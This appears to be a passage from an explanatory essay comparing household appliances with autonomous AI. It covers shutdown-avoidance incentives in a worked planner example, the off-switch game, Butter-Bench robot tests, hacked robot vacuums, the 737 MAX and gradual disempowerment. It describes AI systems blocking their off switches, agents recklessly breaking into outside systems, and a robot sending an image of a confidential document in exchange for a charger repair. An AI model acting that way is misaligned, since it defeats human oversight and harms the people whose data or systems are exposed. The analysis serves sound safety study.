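For the faulty reward to matter, the machine must also be able to empty its own bin onto the floor, and it must either plan ahead or learn from experience that doing so raises its score. An early Roomba that follows fixed rules would clean the same way however anyone scored it. Even a machine that empties its bin to raise its score is far from able to take over, since its owner can pick it up and turn it off.

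### A planner that might be switched off

Suppose a planning program earns 100 points if it finishes a job and nothing if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it simply works, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it first prevents the shutdown, losing 3 points for the time and effort, it scores 100 − 3 = 97.

The program gains those 7 points only if it can both represent and perform the action that prevents the shutdown:

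| What the planner can do | Expected score if it just works | Expected score if it tries to prevent shutdown | Its best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no representation of shutdown and no way to prevent it | 90 | Not an option | Work |
| It could block the switch, but its model doesn't link this to staying on | 90 | 87 | Work |
| It can represent the switch, but cannot reach it | 90 | Not an option | Work |
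| It can represent the switch and block it | 90 | 97 | Prevent shutdown |

In the second row, the planner counts what it loses by blocking the switch but not what it gains, so its estimate is 90 − 3 = 87. A washing machine belongs in the first row. The chance that somebody will pull the plug affects how many loads it finishes but not what it does, because it calculates nothing about the plug.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *V* is the value of finishing and *c* is the penalty for preventing the shutdown, the planner gains *pV* − *c* by preventing it. The gain can be much larger for a long job. With a 10% chance of a shutdown every day for 30 days, the planner would finish only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the time. Preventing shutdowns for the whole month would then be worth more than 90 points, if the penalty were still only 3.

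Designers could make the program lose 20 points for interfering with the switch. Interfering would then score only 77, and just working would be the better plan. But the penalty would have to cover every way of interfering, including ones nobody had thought of. The program would have more ways around the rule if it had more possible actions, and none if it could do only what a washing machine does.

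### How a gradual change can produce new behaviour

The planner example also supports the threshold view. Suppose engineers steadily make the program more capable, so that preventing a shutdown takes less effort. When the effort, *c*, is 12 or 11 points, the program's best plan is to leave the switch alone, but at 9 points its best plan is to block the switch. A small improvement changes the best plan because it takes the program past the point where *pV* = *c*, which is 10 points here.

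Washing machines have thresholds too. The drum's speed changes only in degree, but above a certain speed the laundry stops tumbling and sticks to the wall.

A machine may need several abilities together before anything changes. In the table, being able to block the switch and having a model of what blocking does make a difference only when the machine has both. Years of harmless improvement to one are therefore poor evidence about what will happen when engineers add the other.

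The planner's sharp threshold depends on its exact calculations, however. If its estimates of the cost are off by 2 points on average (a standard deviation of 2, with errors that follow a bell curve), it will behave as follows:

| True cost of preventing shutdown | How often the planner prevents shutdown |
|---|---|
| 14 points | About 2% of the time |
| 12 points | About 16% |
| 10 points | 50% |
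| 8 points | About 84% |

Here the new behaviour appears in a few odd cases before it becomes usual, which could give people some warning. A planner with exact estimates would give no warning until it crossed the threshold.

The point at which behaviour changes also depends on the machine's job, the chance of a shutdown and the means available, so machines would not all become dangerous at the same level of autonomy. The threshold view still explains how the other two views can both be partly right. The underlying abilities come in degrees, as McCarthy and Dennett thought, but a machine that works to keep people from stopping it poses a problem that no washing machine does.

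### When a machine has a reason to accept shutdown

The planner in the example is certain about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, showed that a machine may behave differently if it is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. In their off-switch game, a robot considers an action worth *U* to the person and has three choices:

1. It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth *U*.
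2. It can propose the action and wait. The person either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

If the person always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The person will allow the action if *U* is positive and stop it if *U* is negative, so the robot gets the good outcomes without the bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to it being negative.

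A household robot might find a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth 10 points if they are rubbish and −20 if the owner needs them. If the robot is 70% sure they are rubbish, throwing them away immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. Waiting for a perfectly reliable owner to decide has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, because the owner will save any papers that matter.

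If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether or not the papers matter, waiting is worth 7 × (1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 7 − 13*e*. This is more than 1 point as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. A more confident robot is less tolerant of mistakes:

| How sure the robot is that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect owner | Waiting is better if the owner errs less than |
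|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | about 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 10% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

The numbers are invented, but they match the general result. A robot has a positive reason to keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person wants and the person is reasonably good at choosing. The robot must also treat the person's decision as evidence. If it regards a shutdown as a random event, it learns nothing by waiting.

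Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer to people. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a car that can rightly ignore a toddler must assess whether a person's judgment is poor, and it could wrongly conclude that an adult's is.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people are not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for many patterns of human error and notes that the game applies to any decision a machine could hand to a person, not only shutdown.

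*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each has only part of the information. For example, a robot that sees a pan smoking in the kitchen might expect its owner, in another room, to stop it from rushing there. That decision would be sensible given what the owner knows, but the robot could do better by ignoring it. Some simple attempts to encourage deference under these conditions can reduce it instead.

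A machine that accepts shutdown also has to remain useful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements: people can turn the machine off safely, it neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and it otherwise pursues its goals effectively. A washing machine meets all three without its designers needing a theory of shutdown, because it has no representation of its off switch.

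The robot in the off-switch game leaves the switch alone because it is unsure what its owner wants and expects the owner to choose well. That reason could disappear if the robot became too confident or stopped expecting its owner to choose well. This is good evidence for a difference in kind, since nothing a washing machine detects about a load of laundry could give it a reason to stay on.

### Using appliances to reassure and to alarm

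People have drawn opposite conclusions from the continuity between robots and everyday tools. At the CES panel, Chris Anderson meant to calm people when he said that they already live among robots such as washing machines. Paolo Pirjanian, then chief technology officer of iRobot, compared robots to knives, which have handles to protect the user but can still be used to stab someone. *Robots are surrounding us, but humanity shouldn't be afraid... yet* reports him as saying that robots can be only as lethal as people make them.

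People can misuse a harmless tool such as a knife, and Pirjanian's argument covers such misuse. It leaves out the case that Omohundro and Russell had in mind, in which a machine has a plan that a person could spoil by interfering, so the machine could gain from keeping the person away. A knife has no plan, so the comparison with knives doesn't extend to this case.

The appliance argument has a similar gap. Its premises are that household machines are robots and that they are safe, and its conclusion is that robots are safe. By the same reasoning, tigers would be safe in the living room because house cats are cats and are safe there. A washing machine is safe because it can do only a few things and doesn't resist correction, and other robots don't necessarily share those properties.

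Aylett and Vargas make a better case for calm in *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon* because they argue from what real robots can do. Robot vacuum cleaners jam on Lego bricks, robot mowers need a boundary to keep them on the lawn, and walking robots fall over and run out of battery. "Successful robots keep it simple," they write. They also warn that armed drones would be a definite threat if they could choose their own targets.

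However, Aylett and Vargas's argument depends on machines' limits, so it needs rechecking when those limits change. Aylett and Vargas thought that chatbots soon failed when a conversation went beyond simple questions and answers, which is no longer true. Samuel's reassurance has a similar weakness. Samuel (1981) noted that the calm of an earlier paper by Wiener had rested on how inferior computers were to the brain. Samuel agreed that this gap had narrowed greatly, but called the paper's reassuring conclusion "still valid" and Wiener's later worries "almost paranoid".

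If the difference is only one of degree, everyday machines can also seem more alarming. Alun Anderson (2015), in *AI Will Make Us Smart And Robots Afraid*, argued that AI was "already powerful and scary" in climate models, stock trading and online shopping, and that it might keep changing people's lives almost unnoticed. He worried about who would own it, but not about human-like robots, because he expected people to have powerful AI tools of their own by the time anyone built such robots.

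This version is right that a machine can be important without being noticeable. But his examples have little in common with a takeover. A climate model only makes predictions, and a shopper can ignore a recommended book. A trading program is closer, because it may act before anyone can intervene, as Wiener worried fast machines would. But a program that is too fast for people does not necessarily act to keep them from stopping it.

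The claim that appliances are already taking over therefore fails for much the same reason as the claim that robots are only appliances. Both rely on a shared label as evidence that the machines are equally dangerous. People can also become dependent on machines that never resist them, which is a separate problem.

### Robots run by language models

Pirjanian told the same panel, apparently in January 2015, that robots were "decades if not centuries" away from being able to take over the world. By 2026, AI agents could carry out long tasks on real computer systems. That September, an assessment by Anthropic described models that had recklessly broken into real outside systems while pursuing their tasks in security tests, but had not tried to hide it. These incidents make "centuries" look much too confident, though they were not a takeover and don't prove the forecast wrong. They also show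 that a machine without a body can act on the world in ways its makers did not intend.

Machines with bodies have had more trouble. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models control a small wheeled robot at Andon Labs, an AI testing company. The robot had an iRobot base, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms or vacuum. Ordinary navigation software mapped the area and avoided obstacles. The language model chose one command at a time, such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, taking a photograph or sending a message.

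Six models each tried six tasks five times. Three people steered the same robot through a web interface, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

| Task | Best score by any model | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the person has moved, and ask or search | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
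| Plan a long route in short steps | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its runs (12 of 30), while people averaged 95%. The second-best model had only one fewer success, so the ranking means little, but the difference between models and people is much clearer. Sharrock and colleagues also thought the 60% score for route planning came from luck, because the robot sometimes drifted around a corner after several failed attempts.

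According to DigiTimes, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs concluded that language models "are not ready to be robots". That was a fair summary of the models available in October 2025, but newer models are considerably more capable, so the scores may be out of date.

Some failures mainly endangered the robot. Before the researchers told the model that it had wheels, it tried to drive down stairs. Later, a model drove towards some stairs to photograph them and warn people, but it misjudged the distance and went over the edge.

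Another failure sounded far more sinister than it was, since the robot only failed to dock. During early development, the charging dock malfunctioned while the battery was running low, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced pages of theatrical text. These included a claim that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos", words quoted from the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models.

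Another test showed a more practical risk, that a model might leak confidential information. Sharrock and colleagues simulated a low battery and a broken charger, then offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent an image of the screen, possibly without recognizing that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text on the screen but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers don't report making the same requests when the battery was full, so the test cannot show whether the threat of losing power made any difference.

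A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera could also leak private pictures, but this robot could do so in new ways because its language model let it understand a request, go to a particular desk and send what it found. Its body was about as harmless as a Roomba's, but its software, which an onlooker could not have seen, gave it a wider range of actions.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) later gave several language models control of other bodies, including a robotic arm, a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. They varied how much the models had to do themselves, from commanding the motors directly to giving more general instructions.

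Sharrock and colleagues point out that the skills they tested are not dangerous in themselves. But a model with a perfect score could navigate most buildings, which would make it practical to use robots widely. Its goals and resistance to misuse would then matter much more. Unlike a washing machine, which is safe even when it works perfectly, a robot that is safe only because it gets lost will become less safe as its navigation improves.

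## Is the calm about everyday automation justified?

People are mostly right to be calm about a single appliance. Household machines sometimes injure people or expose their private lives, but recorded injuries are few for the number of machines in use. Automation as a whole is harder to judge, because people could come to depend on many useful machines even if no machine ever resisted them. How much a machine alarms people is also a poor guide to how much harm it does.

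### A broken jaw and a few strands of hair

In November 2016, Samsung recalled about 2.8 million top-loading washing machines in the United States because the top could come off during use. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice, *Samsung Recalls Top-Load Washing Machines Due to Risk of Impact Injuries* (2016), lists 733 reports of detached tops or excessive vibration, along with nine injuries, including a broken jaw. That is about one reported injury for every 310,000 machines, sold over more than five years, though some owners may not have reported injuries.

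Samsung offered a free repair or money towards a new machine of any brand. In the meantime, owners were supposed to wash bedding and other bulky items only on the delicate or waterproof cycle, because a slower spin made the accident less likely.

The commission's chairman, Elliot Kaye, told owners to contact Samsung "before you do another load of laundry", according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung recalls 2.8 million top-loading washing machines in US*. Fortune's *Now Samsung Is Recalling Its Washing Machines Too* (2016), a Reuters report, mentioned the company's recent recall of Note 7 phones in its first sentence. Both reports treated the washing machines as faulty products, not as machines that had turned on their owners.

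Journalists did use that kind of language for a much less harmful accident. On 3 January 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, was asleep on the floor when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair. She could not free herself and called the fire department. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) reports that she lost several strands of hair but escaped serious injury. Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) says that "the robot uprising has officially begun". The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner* mentions a "dystopian future" in which robots turn against their masters, but also explains that the machine had apparently mistaken her hair for dust.

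These writers were at least partly joking, so their jokes are weak evidence of fear. But they do show which accident reminded people of the Frankenstein story. A machine that moves towards a sleeping person looks like an attacker, whereas a washing machine that breaks apart looks broken. In *The dangers of trusting robots*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog contrasted the accident with Stephen Hawking's warning about the end of the human race, and argued that intelligent technology more often harms people by deceiving them than by hurting them physically.

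### When strangers control the machine

A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and an internet connection can let strangers see into a home. In 2020, contractors in Venezuela labelled pictures from test versions of the Roomba to help train its software to recognise objects. They posted at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI, the labelling company, shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures.

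iRobot replied that the pictures came from employees and paid testers who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. Nearly a dozen testers told the magazine that they had concerns about how iRobot handled their data. The agreements they shared allowed iRobot to use images for machine learning, but never stated explicitly that other people would look at them. One tester advised against buying a Roomba at all.

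Pringle (2023) interviewed Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, in *A Roomba photographed a woman on the toilet*. Aitken said that people associate AI with robots and the Terminator, but that what matters is "whether you trust the people behind it". The testers' anger fits this view, since they blamed the company rather than the robot.

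Hackers have also taken control of vacuum cleaners. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that they broke into at least three Ecovacs machines in the United States within a week in May 2024. PC Gamer's *Robot vacuum cleaners are being hacked to spy on your family* reports that one owner, Daniel Swenson, changed his password, but the machine kept shouting racist abuse until he switched it off, and he then kept it in the garage. Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* quotes an owner who concluded, "It could have been worse."

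Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other services, and told customers not to worry excessively. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes one of the hacks because the vacuum cleaner navigates by itself and the abuse caused real harm. But a person chose to make the machine abusive, so the number of recorded "AI incidents" can rise without machines acting on their own initiative any more than before.

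Security flaws found in 2026 affected many more machines. In February, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his new DJI vacuum cleaner with a video game controller. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, DJI's servers gave him owner's access to nearly 7,000 machines in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras and listened through their microphones, but he reported the flaw. DJI announced a fix while thousands of the machines were still exposed, according to DroneXL (2026).

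In July, a researcher known as tokay0 showed that he could use a digital certificate copied from one Shark vacuum cleaner to send commands to others. In 24 hours, he counted 1,517,605 Shark machines in one region of Amazon's cloud, and 44% of them replied to a test message. He took control only of machines he had bought. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that he had told the manufacturer about the flaw on 1 March, more than four months before he published it. According to Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the company fixed the flaw on 20 July, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it.

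The flaw would have let a person, rather than an AI, take over the vacuum cleaners, and their owners could still have picked them up. A reader nonetheless commented below the Tom's Hardware article, "This is how Skynet takes over," referring to the hostile AI in the Terminator films.

The same kind of flaw is more serious in a robot that can do more. Modern Robotics also describes a flaw in Unitree's G1 humanoid robot that let anyone within Bluetooth range take full control of it. A new public database lists 255 security flaws specific to robots, and its compilers judged that 81 of these could seriously affect people's physical safety. They found confirmed fixes for only half of the 255, compared with 90% for flaws in AI software. The existence of a flaw doesn't mean that anyone has exploited it, and some fixes may have gone unrecorded. Still, some people in Bitkom's survey avoided smart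 home devices for fear of hackers, and such hacking does happen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A flight-control system that few passengers had heard of contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board, far more than any of these household incidents.

The system was called MCAS, short for Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. The aircraft's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like the older models. In the accidents, it worked roughly like this:

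1. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too high.
2. MCAS relied on that one sensor, so it moved part of the tail to push the nose down.
3. The pilots corrected this and brought the nose back up.
4. The sensor was still giving a false reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The pilots could cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but first they had to work out what was happening. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that a US congressional committee found Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from pilots, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

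Like a washing machine, MCAS applied stored rules to sensor readings and could take very few actions. It had no model of the pilots and no reason to stay on, yet it repeatedly counteracted their attempts to correct it. A machine can therefore override people with fatal results without any of the abilities that would let an AI agent plan to avoid shutdown. A washing machine's narrow range of actions makes it safe partly because none of those actions puts hundreds of lives at risk.

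The House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and poor oversight by the FAA. It did not treat them as a case of a machine acting on its own. This was reasonable, since MCAS did what its designers had programmed it to do. It is less clear how the public saw the crashes. People were alarmed, and regulators grounded the aircraft around the world, but a person can refuse to board a 737 MAX without thinking of it as a robot. If people blame only the manufacturer whenever automation kills someone, their fear of autonomous machines may stay the same however much harm automation does.

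An article in ANU Reporter, the magazine of the Australian National University, argues that the real Frankenstein problem is the unintended effects of mundane software. One example is Australia's "robo-debt" programme, in which the government relied on automated data-matching and pursued tens of thousands of people for money they did not owe. The article concludes that killer robots are "the least of our problems". Its examples show that mundane automation can do serious harm, but they do not show that other dangers are small.

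### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control by handing over tasks one at a time, each for a good reason. E. M. Forster imagined this in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". In the story, people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. They look after it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", because each worker knows one part and nobody understands the whole. When the bathwater begins to smell, people complain, then get used to it. The Machine eventually breaks down, and the people who depend on it die.

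The Machine never rebels, so the story is closer to Winner's warning about neglected technology than to a sudden takeover by a capable AI agent. As fiction, it can show how such a loss might happen but not how likely it is.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a detailed argument that AI could have a similar effect. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work.
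2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most kinds of work. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.
3. People earn less, so they have less influence as consumers, and strikes lose their force. Governments that can tax AI profits have less need of their citizens.
4. Losing influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.
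5. Eventually, people can no longer direct resources or affect important decisions, and they may be unable to meet their basic needs.

This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Each one could do exactly what its user asked while the overall result moved further from what people want.

The third step relies on a comparison with countries whose governments rely on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers, which Kulveit and colleagues argue makes them less responsive to their citizens. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and about 60% of national income goes to workers, so most economic activity still involves people producing things for other people.

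Kulveit and colleagues include washing clothes among the narrow tasks that earlier machines took over. People whose tasks were automated could move into more complex work, but AI might do that work too. A washing machine is therefore not an early stage of the process they describe. They also note that workers' share of the US economy has stayed close to 60% for more than a century, including the years when washing machines spread.

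Parts of the argument have historical precedents. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. But the argument as a whole is a forecast, and it depends on AI replacing people in nearly all kinds of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while some essential jobs still needed people, the people in those jobs would keep some bargaining power.

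Another account, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), describes small disruptions that gradually weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Forster's story follows this pattern. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario needs no such event, so a society watching for a crisis might not notice what was happening.

### Whether people could take the tasks back

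One reply is that machines are replaceable. Someone whose washing machine breaks can buy another, go to a launderette or wash clothes by hand. This reply holds as long as the alternatives exist and do not share the same fault. The Shark flaw, by contrast, could have affected many machines at once.

Alternatives can also disappear with few people noticing. In *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an essay for the Computer History Museum, Weber (2021) observes that few people now remember the laundresses and telephone operators whose work machines took over. Weber borrows the conservationists' term "shifting baselines" for the way people accept slow changes as normal.

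Losing the laundresses matters little, because almost anyone could learn to wash clothes by hand in an afternoon. But if farm machinery stopped working everywhere, people could hardly learn to replace it before food reserves ran out. Weber notes that less than a tenth of workers in industrialised countries produce all the food, with a great deal of help from machines, and that the world's reserves would last 70 to 90 days. Farmers still decide what to plant, however, so people depend on these machines but have not lost control of them.

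A second reply is that people can take back each task they delegate. Swenson did so when he put his vacuum cleaner in the garage, and it left him with little more than some extra cleaning. A company with competitors may find this much harder.

Suppose two firms each earn 10 points of profit while people check their AI systems' decisions. Dropping the checks saves a firm 4 points and wins it 5 points of business from a rival that keeps them. But it also lets through errors that damage the whole market, costing each firm 6 points. These numbers are invented. The table shows the first firm's profit:

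| First firm's choice | The rival keeps human checks | The rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human checks | 10 | −1 |
| Drop human checks | 13 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the first firm earns more by dropping the checks. The same is true of the rival, so both drop them and earn 2 points each instead of 10. Either firm would lose money if it brought the checks back alone.

The loss of human skills is another obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in abilities they think AI will soon replace. A firm that later wanted to hire human experts again might find that nobody had trained for the job.

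A law that required every firm to keep human checks would solve the problem in the table. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would be under pressure to use AI too, and that relying on governments to protect people from the economy would give the state more power over its citizens. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people could still act together in time. The 737 MAX gives some reason for optimism, because regulators grounded it within days of the second crash. But they were reacting to hundreds of deaths in two very similar accidents, and a slow loss of influence might never produce such an obvious warning.

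Automation also benefits people by freeing their time, and the owners in Whillans and colleagues' research were happier than other people. But free time does not give people influence. Someone with a comfortable state income and no job could have less say in society than an overworked employee who can go on strike.

Automation has also freed less time than some people expected. Weber notes that economists once predicted a 15-hour working week, but people found new kinds of work instead. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, this was partly a good thing, because the economy still depended on people.

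### One appliance and automation as a whole

Calm about a single washing machine is justified. Slovic's work on risk suggests that people underestimate the danger appliances pose to them, but even in the Samsung recall, reported injuries were rare. An owner who responds to recalls need not think much about the machine otherwise. A vacuum cleaner with a camera and an internet connection deserves more caution because the manufacturer's security may be weak. Owners can reduce that risk by choosing a model that works offline.

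Calm about automation as a whole has much weaker support, since people may be calm only because they have forgotten the systems they depend on, as Winner warned. This does not mean people are already losing control. The steady share of income going to workers in the United States is some evidence that earlier automation did not cause people to lose control.

For each task, it is more useful to ask whether people could stop the machine and whether they could manage without it. People can stop a washing machine, and they could wash clothes by hand. Pilots of the 737 MAX who did not know what they needed to switch off could not stop its automated system, and modern farming probably could not manage without its machines.
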